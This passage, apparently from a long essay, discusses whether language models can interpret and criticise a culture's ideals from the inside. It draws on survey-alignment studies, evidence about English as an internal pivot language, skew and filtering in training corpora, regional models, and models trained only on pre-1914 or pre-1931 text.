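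That conclusion is probably too strong. A country's position in this comparison is an average over many respondents, while a model set to give its most likely answer behaves more like one person filling in the form, and a single Jordanian may be far from the Jordanian average. People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its options. The study compared the models with differences between countries but did not test how much people's answers shift when the options are reversed. The study notes that the assumptions behind such tests may still hold in narrow cases. The fragility weakens specific claims, such as the claim that GPT-4o is nearer to Finland than to the Netherlands, more than it weakens the evidence for a general tilt toward rich Western countries, which different teams have found with different questions and measures.

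Later evidence for the tilt is mixed. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models from different countries and found that their answers for every society clustered near the middle of the scales, as the nowhere version predicts. But the United States was by far the easiest country for the models to match, which fits the center version better.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested three small models that anyone can download: an American one (Gemma3-12B), a Polish one (Bielik-11B-v3) and a Chinese one (Qwen3-4B). They asked each to answer as 63 kinds of people from those three countries, defined by sex, age, education and nationality, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. They scored the mismatch from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, based on how much of a model's distribution of answers would have to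 shift, and how far along the scale, to match what people said. No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model's score for China, 0.436, was the worst of the nine pairings of model and country. Qwen3-4B is about a third the size of the others, so the test can't separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its size. It does show that a model built in a country won't necessarily represent the people who live there.

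The Polish model did worst on elderly Americans. If that is typical, "the center" is a misleading name for the source of these models' values, because elderly Americans belong to the center too. The models' values may be closer to those of the younger and better educated people who write most of what is online. Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained the model further on the five groups it had represented worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. They report that this reduced its bias by 16.8% and improved results for all five groups, but elderly Chinese people then became the worst-represented group. Developers can evidently shift a model's bias with little data, but removing it is harder.

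A study by David Rozado bears on the developer version. He gave political questionnaires to many models and found that most conversational ones leaned left, while models that had only been pretrained were comparatively neutral. This suggests that the lean comes from post-training, but it isn't conclusive, because a pretrained model that answered more or less at random would also look neutral.

All these tests rely on surveys, which give only what Clifford Geertz called thin descriptions, and better survey methods would not change that. A thin description reports that people of some kind believe something, while a thick one includes how those people explain it themselves. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024), which borrows Geertz's distinction, reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Most used a region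 or a language to stand for it. A connected critic of Jordan will disagree with the Jordanian average about whatever he is criticizing, while arguing from ideals his opponents also hold. A model could match the average on every question and still be unable to criticize in this way. The surveys are better evidence about the standards a model applies when nobody has told it which to use, and they show that it seldom starts from those of the society it is asked to judge.

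### English on the inside

Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of culture that examined what happens inside a model. Separate research does look inside models, to test whether they process other languages through English. If they do, that might seem to confirm the center version, since the model would be judging every culture through English.

A model transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. A technique called the logit lens shows which word the model would predict if it stopped partway through. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied this technique to Meta's Llama-2 models. Partway through a task in another language, the internal state was closer to the English word for the right answer than to the word the model eventually produced. The paper proposes that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because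 of the training data. The models would then be relying on English more for meaning than for vocabulary. The paper does not claim that they translate into English and back.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found a similar pattern for words that carry content. The researchers also tried to steer what models wrote in other languages by adding a direction to the models' internal states, and directions derived from English worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in. Yet the models stored facts in a form shared across languages, so the researchers could change the language of an answer without changing the fact.

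A model's pivot language, if it has one, depends on the training text its developer chose and need not be English. About 89% of Llama-2's training text was English, and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on Japanese fall back on Japanese instead. It also cites evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents some concepts independently of any particular language.

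Work from 2026 extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave such models mathematical problems in 11 languages. The models often settled on an answer before they had finished writing out the steps, and their internal predictions developed in much the same way in every language, broadly matching the pattern in English. The written steps vary more between languages. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge, one model reasoned mostly in Japanese about Japanese questions but in English about Thai ones. This finding rests on 15 answers per language, and only seven of the Thai answers showed any reasoning. *ReasonXL* (2026) confirms that models still default to English for their intermediate steps, but shows that further training can change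 a model's reasoning language with little loss of accuracy. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) sums up the internal evidence as a mixture of shared and language-specific activity, whose roles differ from layer to layer.

None of this shows that a model judges by English or American standards. Gandhi studied law in London and wrote a good deal in English, and Walzer still counts him among the connected critics. But a model could lose a distinction made in another language when it pivots through English. Amos changed the word *lahatz* to *ashok*, and English Bibles often translate both as "oppress", so a model whose internal concepts closely followed the English word could miss that he had extended the old idea to something new. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model's middle layers represent the two Hebrew words differently.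 The studies so far have mostly used translation, facts, medicine and mathematics, where losing such a distinction would rarely change the answer.

### What an outsider can still say

Even if a model is a detached critic in most of the cases that matter, it could still appeal to the minimal code, as Jonah did in Nineveh with no knowledge of the city. Walzer gives the historical example of some Spaniards in sixteenth-century Central America who condemned the Aztecs' human sacrifices as "against nature", without relying on Catholic doctrine. He thinks they may have been right. Their argument needed explaining, but nobody had to convert to accept it, and he suggests that it may have connected with the feelings of the victims. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that Spain had no right to enforce natural law on people who did not acknowledge it, but that it could defend the innocent,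 because no man can give another the right to kill him for sacrifice.

This kind of criticism requires little interpretive access, and some people need it more than any other kind. Walzer concedes that refugees and exiles depend on a morality worked out among strangers, as they depend on hotels. A domestic worker abroad, for example, may have an employer who beats her and keeps her passport. A model can correctly tell her that this is cruel even if neither of them knows anything about the local ideals of hospitality.

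In the Spanish case, Walzer says, the argument from nature served in practice mainly to justify conquest. The case is also a warning that a critic from the center can easily mistake his own values for the minimal code. One of the ten questions behind the map of values is whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Someone who condemned Jordanians for saying yes would be applying a standard from outside their culture, and the minimal code's prohibitions on murder and cruelty would not support him.

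Walzer adds that people readily discount universal principles when a critic applies them only to their own society. A model could in theory avoid this by applying the same principle everywhere, but one study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 11 countries and added a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose every time. When they removed that option, the model ranked the countries again.

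## What uneven corpora do to a model's reading of a tradition

If a model judges Jordan by foreign standards, what it has read about Jordan may be part of the reason. A training set contains a small and lopsided selection of what any people has said about its own ideals. People say far more than they write, and libraries, web crawlers and developers' filters keep only some of the writing. These losses affect apologetic and critical readings unevenly, because critics often depend on the kind of material that disappears first.

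### Prayer and argument in the streets

Amos relied on a kind of religious talk that official records would probably not have preserved. Walzer thinks prophecy like his was possible only because priests and royal officials had fairly little control over everyday life in ancient Israel. People held court at the city gates and discussed religion in the streets. The biblical scholar Moshe Greenberg has shown that they also prayed spontaneously, without a priest. Deuteronomy tells every Israelite to talk about the law at home and on the road, when lying down and when getting up (6:7). Amos would not have found an audience without this lay culture of prayer and argument, which did not depend on pilgrimage or sacrifice.

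Walzer doubts that Amos was the first person to notice lenders breaking the law of the pledge. He thinks the prophets' new emphasis on the Exodus laws came out of arguments in the cities, which he says are "easy to imagine". No record of any particular argument survives. Temple clerks had reason to record offerings and palace clerks to record taxes, but neither had much reason to write down what a debtor said at the gate. If a model's only source on Israel's religion were their archives, it would have a lot of information about burnt offerings and very little about the arguments that made Amos intelligible.

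Walzer suggests that Amos may also have known a version of the Exodus story that is now lost. Amos asks whether Israel brought God sacrifices during its forty years in the wilderness (5:25), and he plainly expects the answer to be no, but in the surviving story the answer is yes. If Walzer is right, part of Amos's case for putting justice above sacrifice rested on a text or tale that neither people nor language models can now consult.

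The written record doesn't always favor the powerful, though. People copied and repeated Amos's words but nobody preserved a book of Amaziah, so a corpus of this tradition contains a great deal from the critics of the shrines and only a few lines from the priest. Officials also sometimes write down what the people they persecute say. The historian Carlo Ginzburg used Inquisition files to reconstruct the ideas of Menocchio, a sixteenth-century miller in northern Italy. Menocchio had told his judges that the world formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk, and that angels appeared in it like worms. Such records survive by luck, and a man on trial for heresy doesn't talk as he would to his neighbors.

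Governments still write some of the text that models are trained on. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, measures how many pages from such outlets appear in the English part of FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. Their share fell from 0.4–0.5% of pages in the 2014 crawls to 0.2–0.3% in crawls from the first eight months of 2020. Over the same period, the proportion of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent state broadcasters and the like, rose from 31–45% to 64–69%. English has so many other publishers that these pages can't have much influence. But in a language with few independent publishers, the official account of an ideal could easily be most of what a model reads about it.

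### From paper to the crawl

Someone has to turn written work into machine-readable text before a model can train on it. Google's book-scanning project began in 2004 with the libraries of Harvard, Stanford, Michigan and Oxford universities and the New York Public Library. These libraries own books from most of the world, but their librarians bought them mainly for readers in Britain and the United States. The libraries are more likely to have a British official's memoir of Amman than a pamphlet that workers there passed around in the same years. The software that converts scanned pages into text also makes more mistakes with handwriting and with scripts that few developers have worked on.

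Most training text comes from the web, and developers get much of it from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly downloads a large sample of public pages and gives the data away. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased toward English. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish, 0.7% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic.

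Those shares are more informative when compared with the number of people who speak each language. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give both figures for 30 languages. The last column of this table shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages (%) | Share per 10 million speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 0.27 |
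| German | 135 | 5.98 | 0.44 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.05 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0.02 |

The crawl contains about 38 times as much text per speaker in Finnish as in Arabic. Arabic still has more pages in total, so this ratio doesn't explain why GPT-4o's default answers fell so near Finland's and so far from Jordan's. But the Arabic pages come from more than twenty countries, so Jordanians wrote only a fraction of them. The datasets that developers share are even more lopsided. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) finds that 57.4% of the data volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, is in English alone and 0.2% is in Arabic, which 4.1% of the world's people speak.

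The crawl shares are rough measures. Common Crawl counts pages by their main language rather than counting words, and its software recognizes only 160 languages. The crawler also skips sites whose owners ask it to stay away and avoids overloading servers, so the biggest sites tend to be underrepresented. Developers usually sort pages by language before training, and errors at this step put small languages at a further disadvantage. Common Crawl reports that the best of eight popular language-identification programs scored 60 out of 100 on a test made from real web text, far below what it scored on cleaner text. Mislabeled pages may be grouped with another language or discarded.

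A tradition can also be written in more than one language. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so the small share of Tagalog understates how much Filipinos have written. But people may say different things in a language read worldwide than in one they use mostly with each other, and members of a tradition are more likely to argue among themselves in the second.

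Language models now write part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of Common Crawl pages that contain text AI generated or edited. In August 2026, the share for bilingual pages was 12.7 percentage points lower than the share for English-only pages, and 0.61 times as high. This implies a share of about 33% for English-only pages, up from less than 3% in February 2023 by the same calculation. The estimates depend on detectors that work better in some languages than in others. If models mostly repeat the common reading of an ideal, that reading will become even more common in the next corpus without anyone in the tradition having argued for it.

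### What filters remove

Before training a model, developers discard duplicates, spam, and pages that automatic filters classify as harmful or low quality from the text a crawler collects. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a corpus Google made by cleaning one web crawl. One cleaning step removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The audit found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English but only 6% of those in the English typical of white Americans. The filter also removed harmless writing by gay people and sex educators, because it ignored how a writer used a word.

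To build a quality filter, developers train a classifier on writing they approve of, then keep the pages that resemble it. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues imitated the filter behind GPT-3 and ran it on American high school newspapers, which cover much the same topics everywhere. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, summarizes their finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and on web pages popular with Reddit users tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. In a tradition's record, such a filter would likely favor a ministry's account of its credit policy over a debtor's complaint on a neighborhood forum, because the ministry's account reads much more like an encyclopedia.

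*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counted how many mentions of named people, places and organizations different filters removed. A list of sexual terms removed between 1% and 4.2% of them, while quality filters that compare documents with approved ones removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. Most of the harmful text survived quality filtering, so developers can't justify the larger losses on safety grounds. They can justify them by arguing that the filtering makes models more capable, which is usually why they do it.

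The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four harm filters on sentences from 102,727 English documents that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. One filter, a list of sexual terms, accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Another, a list of slurs, showed a small difference in the opposite direction. These percentages don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people a corpus loses, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

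Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. That figure overstates how often the filters go wrong in ordinary use, because the team deliberately picked many cases on which the filters disagreed. The differences between filters are more informative. Of the flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the list of sexual terms caught 99.3% and a widely used toxicity classifier caught 8.1%. Depending on which of these two published filters a developer chose, they could lose almost all of these sentences or few of them, probably without looking at any.

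Such losses matter for criticism because people who complain of mistreatment often have to quote it. If a woman reports what her employer called her, she will repeat his words, and a filter that counts words will treat her complaint the same way as his insult. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is still underrepresented and misrepresented in many recent open corpora. A model trained on them may therefore have learned more from the African American tradition's sermons and speeches than from its everyday arguments.

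### Translations and other people's accounts

A model learns about a people that writes little online partly through translation. Burkert and colleagues tested how well models preserve meaning by having them translate English sentences into another language and back, then comparing the results with the originals. The quality of these round-trip translations had a correlation of 0.86 with the language's share of Common Crawl on a logarithmic scale. Newer models have narrowed the gap between languages. Fluency was a poor guide to competence, because models that translated well often did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had made deliberately hard. A model might write fluent Finnish and still accept an incorrect suffix.

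The team works for a company that sells language services, but the result is plausible and fits what other researchers have found. The test is also limited as evidence about interpreting a tradition, because every round trip starts in English. It measures how well English meanings survive in Nepali, so a distinction like the one between *lahatz* and *ashok* would never come up. Testing whether Nepali ideals survive in English would require starting from Nepali.

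Developers can enlarge a small language's share by translating English text into it, but this gives the model more of the language without more of the tradition. An American civics textbook translated into Arabic uses the Arabic word for equality in its American sense, and a model that learned the word from many such books would use it that way too. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge built from local sources, accordingly recommends training on native text about regional institutions and customs instead of translations. It also found that letting models search the web didn't reliably close gaps in their cultural knowledge, and it suggests connecting them to authoritative local sources. That would help with part 1 of interpretive access, knowing a tradition's stated norms. It could hurt with part 3, because authoritative sources can oppose a tradition's critics, as Amaziah, the priest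 at Beth-El, did when he told the prophet Amos to stop prophesying there.

Much of the other text about a culture comes from outsiders. English pages outnumber Arabic pages in the July crawl by 62 to 1. If one English page in 62 mentioned Arab life, there would be as many of those pages as Arabic pages on all subjects. The equivalent share is about one English page in 775 for Nepali and roughly one in 400,000 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Arabs, Nepalis and Bhutanese write some of those English pages, but tourists, journalists, aid workers and foreign scholars write many of them.

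Outsiders usually produce thin descriptions, in Geertz's sense, and they also bring their own categories. Adilazuarda and colleagues noticed such categories even in research meant to expose cultural bias. The studies they reviewed mostly divided people by attributes that matter in Western debates about diversity, and largely missed others, such as caste. A model trained on a thousand foreign accounts of a village may learn that its members defer to elders but not what a young member could say to an elder who was in the wrong. A patient foreign observer can do much better, and sometimes the only written account of a practice is by one, but such work is a tiny part of what outsiders write.

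### How a common reading crowds out a rare one

These losses matter more because critics usually don't argue from the most common reading of their tradition. Walzer takes his account of this from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that the intellectuals who defend a ruling class have to persuade people who have ideas of their own, and so make concessions to them. For example, middle-class defenders of legal equality also tell workers that everyone is a citizen and nobody is better than anyone else. Later radicals found their larger meanings of equality in such concessions. Gramsci describes those radicals as changing the "relative weight" of elements in the old ideology, so that what was secondary becomes primary.

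Pretraining also weights the elements of a tradition by how often they occur in similar text. A critic may raise a subordinate meaning to first place, but a text predictor will by default rank it where most writers did. If Gramsci is right that the concessions are part of the official ideology, even a corpus of official writing contains the critic's starting point. The novelist Ignazio Silone, whom Walzer quotes, said that revolutionaries begin by taking seriously the principles their own teachers taught them. Those principles are in a model's training text too, but it may lack the testimony to compare them with, from people for whom the principles are a mockery. Anatole France supplied some of that testimony when he wrote that equality guarantees everyone an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris.

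An invented example shows how much a prompt can increase a model's use of a rare reading, and how a filter can undo that increase. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about what equality means in some society. In 800 of them, it means equal treatment by the law. Another 150 are an outsider's description of the society, and 50 give a dissenting reading, in which the gap between owners and laborers violates equality. Without a hint in the prompt, a model that has learned these proportions will produce the dissenting reading 5% of the time.

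Now suppose that a user's prompt mentions the wages of the people who clean the courthouse. Wording like this turns up in 40% of the dissenting passages but in only 1% of each of the other kinds. By the same reasoning that let a prompt identify one society in a mixture of two, the probability of the dissenting reading becomes

$$\frac{50 \times 0.40}{800 \times 0.01 + 150 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 0.40} = \frac{20}{29.5} \approx 0.68$$

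The rare reading has gone from 5% to 68%, and nobody had to retrain the model. But suppose that before training a quality filter kept 90% of the formal passages, 90% of the outsider's and 30% of the dissenting ones, perhaps because laborers' newsletters look less like an encyclopedia. That leaves 720, 135 and 15. With the same prompt the probability is now

$$\frac{15 \times 0.40}{720 \times 0.01 + 135 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.40} = \frac{6}{14.55} \approx 0.41$$

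The formal reading leads again, with about 49%. The filter has cut the odds of the dissenting reading to a third of what they were, so the user would need a prompt three times as distinctive to compensate. If the filter had removed all 50 passages, the model could reach the dissenting reading only by working it out from other material, whatever the prompt. This example simplifies how real models behave. They may learn a reading badly from 15 passages, and post-training can make that reading more or less likely. Developers can also count rare passages several times in training, which would offset the filter if they knew what it had removed.

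Even the 68% depends on the user. Someone who already suspects that the law's equality leaves out the cleaners will mention their wages and get a useful answer, but someone who only asks what equality means in that society will usually get the formal reading and may never learn that anyone disputes it. Conditioning therefore helps people who are already critical more than it helps others become critical. It also raises the probability of the dissenting reading because the prompt resembles the dissenters' prose, which is no evidence that theirs is the better account of equality.

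### Arabic without Arab life

In "Which Humans?" (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT models of the time with people from 65 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. They also gave the models a task that psychologists use to compare habits of thought, which involves choosing the two items that go together from a set of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Pairing hair with beard reflects an abstract category, while pairing hair with shampoo reflects how people use things. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' responses resembled those of its people, a strong correlation of −0.70. The correlation can't show whether the corpus or later training produced this pattern.

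In "Having Beer after Prayer?" (2023), Tarek Naous and colleagues tested 16 language models using 628 natural Arabic prompts and more than 20,000 Arab and Western names of people, foods, places and other things. The title refers to a model that suggested alcohol when completing an Arabic sentence about going out for a drink with friends after evening prayers. The models often failed to adapt to Arab settings even when the wording made the setting plain, and their stories about characters with Arab names relied on stereotypes such as poverty.

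Naous and colleagues also looked at six Arabic corpora that developers use for pretraining. They concluded that common sources, including the Arabic Wikipedia, may be poorly suited to building culturally aware models unless developers adjust them. Plenty of Arabic text is about the West, so even Arabic's small share of the crawl overstates how much of the training text is Arabs writing about Arab life. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and a current one would probably not offer beer after prayers. Obvious blunders like that are the easiest to fix, because anyone who knows the tradition will spot them. It is harder to notice when a model substitutes a formal reading of equality for a disputed one, because the answer looks good.

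### Models built for one region

If the trouble lies in the corpus, local developers should be able to do better with local text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this in India by comparing six models made for Indian users with six general ones. On 94 survey questions that divide Indian from American opinion, three of the Indian models leaned significantly toward American answers and the other three leaned neither way. Sarvam-M, the most capable Indian model, leaned toward the American side by 22% of the maximum possible, more than the general model it was built on, from the French company Mistral. On the map of values from the survey studies, every Indian model under ordinary prompting was farther from the average Indian than the average American was.

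The distance between a model's answers and a country's survey responses can conceal the model's agreement with that country's ideals. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indians said very good and 17% said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That poorly reflects Indian opinion, and American opinion as well, since 63% of Americans chose that answer. But it agrees with India's constitution, which an Indian critic of military rule would probably use to make the case.

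Questions about customs come closer to part 1 of interpretive access. The study used 46 such questions about India and 20 about the United States, and compared four Indian models with the general models they were built from.

| General model → Indian model | Correct on India (%) | Correct on the United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra-7B | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama-2-7B → Airavata-7B | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
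| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta-8B | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B → Sarvam-M-24B | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only one of the four models learned anything about India on balance. The smaller changes deserve little weight, because two percentage points on 46 questions is less than one question, and Agarwal and colleagues could call such a difference significant only by counting repeated trials of the same questions. Gajendra's loss of 12 points is harder to dismiss. Most of these models are small and now old. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to a shortage of culturally grounded text, above all in pretraining. That is plausible, but their clearest comparisons test the effect of fine-tuning models that were already trained, so they don't show how a model pretrained largely on Indian writing would perform.

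The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about a favorite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a vacation. Some wrote unaided, and others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models introduced Westernized or exoticized phrasing. The exoticized phrasing is more revealing because it describes a festival as an outsider would. Even Sarvam-M, which was built in India, suggested such phrasing to Indians writing about their own celebrations.

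*The Masked Advantage* (2026) provides more favorable evidence for regional models. It compared how well models answer questions about a culture in that culture's own language and in English translation. For most languages, English worked better or made no difference. Chinese and French, which both have a great deal of text, were the clearest exceptions. The developer's country also mattered. Models from the United Arab Emirates gained 0.94 on the study's scale of ability when asked in Arabic, although models in general did slightly worse in Arabic than in English. Chinese models gained 0.79 in Chinese, and French models gained 0.32 in French.

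This measures how much a model improves when a question is in the local language, so a large gain could partly reflect weak English. It doesn't show that an Emirati model has more knowledge of Arab life than a leading American one. Still, it suggests that some local knowledge is available only through the local language, and that developers can give a model access to it by investing in that language. The Indian results suggest that adding a little regional training to a general model often doesn't provide that access. Neither study tested whether the models could identify what Indians or Emiratis disagree about, which is what a critic most needs to know.

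### Insiders read a partial record too

Defenders of the texts can reply that no member of a tradition has read a fair sample of it either. A lender's son at Beth-El would have grown up with the apologetic reading of the Sabbath and perhaps nothing else. Members learn their history from government-approved schoolbooks and their scripture from the passages a preacher likes. They sometimes even learn their tradition from outsiders. Gandhi first read the Bhagavad Gita as a law student in London, in Edwin Arnold's English verse translation, and it became central to his thought. A model is at least trained on the schoolbook, the banned pamphlet and the foreigner's account, so its training may cover quarrels that many members have never heard of.

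The comparison with human readers holds for gaps in reading, since nobody would have interpretive access if partial reading ruled it out. It also holds for the tilt toward official sources, which affects any child with one textbook at least as much as it affects a model.

Members of a tradition can correct their reading of its texts using what they learned outside them. Gandhi came to Arnold's translation of the Bhagavad Gita after a childhood with a mother who fasted and prayed, so he could compare an English poet's Hinduism with hers. In Deuteronomy, people are expected to learn the law by talking about it at home as well as by hearing it read. Members learn unwritten parts of the tradition this way, which archives often leave out.

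Members of a tradition also have different gaps in what they know of it. The lender's son and the debtor's daughter have heard different things, so each can tell the other something new when they argue. Different companies train their models on overlapping crawls and often use similar filters, so a reading absent from one model is likely to be absent from the others. The debates between models with different perspectives that Farrell and colleagues proposed as a remedy for sameness would do little here unless the models were also trained on different texts. This is perhaps the best argument for building regional models.

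A member of a tradition who suspects that the record leaves someone out can go and ask. The prophet Amos could talk to a debtor whose cloak was lying beside the altar. A model can sometimes point out that the sources on a practice come mostly from those who profit from it, because historians and activists have often complained of this in writing. But a user has to go and find the people left out, and will then learn something about the tradition that the corpus doesn't contain.

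## Models confined to the texts of one period or one religion

If a leading model criticizes Victorian mill owners in terms a Victorian would have accepted, it may be drawing on Victorian ideals or on later historians, novelists and activists who condemned the mills. Its training data includes all of these, so the criticism alone doesn't show which it used. A period model, trained only on texts written before a cutoff date, removes much of this doubt because its interpretation of an ideal should come from those texts. Training such a model is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a culture's texts are enough for a model to interpret that culture's ideals, because it excludes the rest of the world's writing.

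The competing views predict different results. If texts are enough to understand a culture's ideals, a large model trained only on one period's texts should be able to argue from that period's ideals, as historians do using documents. If understanding requires taking part in the culture, the model should repeat the period's opinions but go wrong on new cases. If models are detached critics because of all the other texts they were trained on, a model trained on nothing written since 1913 should be less detached.

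Training a model on one period's texts is a rough test of whether it can interpret a tradition's ideals, because a period contains many traditions. English writing from before 1913 includes works by mill owners and their opponents, Anglican sermons, American law and translations of Confucius. Period models are also small by current standards, since there is far less old text than web text, so a failure to interpret those ideals might show only that the model was weak.

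### Sounding like 1914

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers would prefer to have an existing model imitate the prose of the past. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared three ways to generate period prose. They prompted GPT-4o with a paragraph from a book first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 pairs of passages from such books. They also used GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

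People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers first evaluated the models' output with a program they had trained to estimate when a text was published. They compared the distribution of its estimates for the output with that for real passages, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

The researchers chose 250 passages for a test with human judges, all on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers at the time often blamed on a fungus. Others described distant countries in the racial generalizations of the period. The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on these questions and answers. Three experts then decided whether each model's answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. A new group of experts later saw four answers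 to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book.

| Source of the text | Divergence from real passages | Answers experts called plausible | Times experts picked it as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.310 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | not tested | not tested |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | – | not tested | 56% |

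Prompting clearly failed, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one slightly increased the divergence. The fine-tuned model's answers passed the program's test, but experts picked the real passage almost twice as often as the model's answer. In the plausibility test, the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and they had trouble deciding how ethnocentric an answer from 1914 should be.

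Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text. That conclusion rests on the failure of methods that take less compute, because no human judge rated GPT-1914, whose prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's, and the automatic judge measured only style. Sounding like 1914 is useful for part 4 of interpretive access, putting criticism so that members recognize it as theirs. But Amos's listeners recognized the charge about the garments, which an outsider who had mastered their style could have missed.

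### Keeping the present out

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes a much larger period model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of that text. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which sometimes record the words of servants and pawnbrokers, make up 0.07%. Like most written records, the corpus overrepresents people who published books.

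A model pretrained only on old text would still pick up modern views from ordinary post-training. The examples and scores used in post-training come from living people or a current model, and they reflect present-day ideas of what a good answer is. For example, a tactful, balanced reply about whether a wife should obey her husband would be modern even if every fact in it dated from 1913.

Luo and colleagues therefore restricted the vocabulary of the answers. They accepted an answer *y* only if it satisfied

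$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

Here V(p) is the set of words in a source passage from before the cutoff, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". One set has 1,000 examples made this way, plus 30 dialogues. Half of the dialogues come from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 and keep the speeches word for word. A version of the period model wrote the questions for a second set of 287,860 examples.

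This keeps out words like "stakeholder", but it doesn't guarantee that the model's judgments belong to the period, since a modern opinion about wives can be expressed entirely in Victorian words. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller set, and an AI judge ranked the candidate answers, so modern preferences may have affected which Victorian sentences the model learned from.

To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The base model's prediction error on descriptions of these events averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. They also asked models about 1,744 of the events. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones. These results suggest that the cutoff worked,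 but also that the model has limited knowledge of its own period.

An early version of TypewriterLM described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, whose later volumes were included because the catalog gave the whole series the date of its first volume, 1789. A few such pages could teach a model an argument about equality that nobody had made by 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after the cutoff may also have leaked in, and that their benchmark would not detect them.

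Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) relied more on modern models to train talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. *Introducing talkie* reports that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English, then taught it to answer questions using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored its answers during reinforcement learning, and they trained it again on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They say this kind of feedback inevitably makes a model's behavior anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after receiving it. On Luo and colleagues' test, talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, far more than any other period model. The manuals are also slanted, since an etiquette book explains what polite society expected of a servant but seldom what the servant thought of it.

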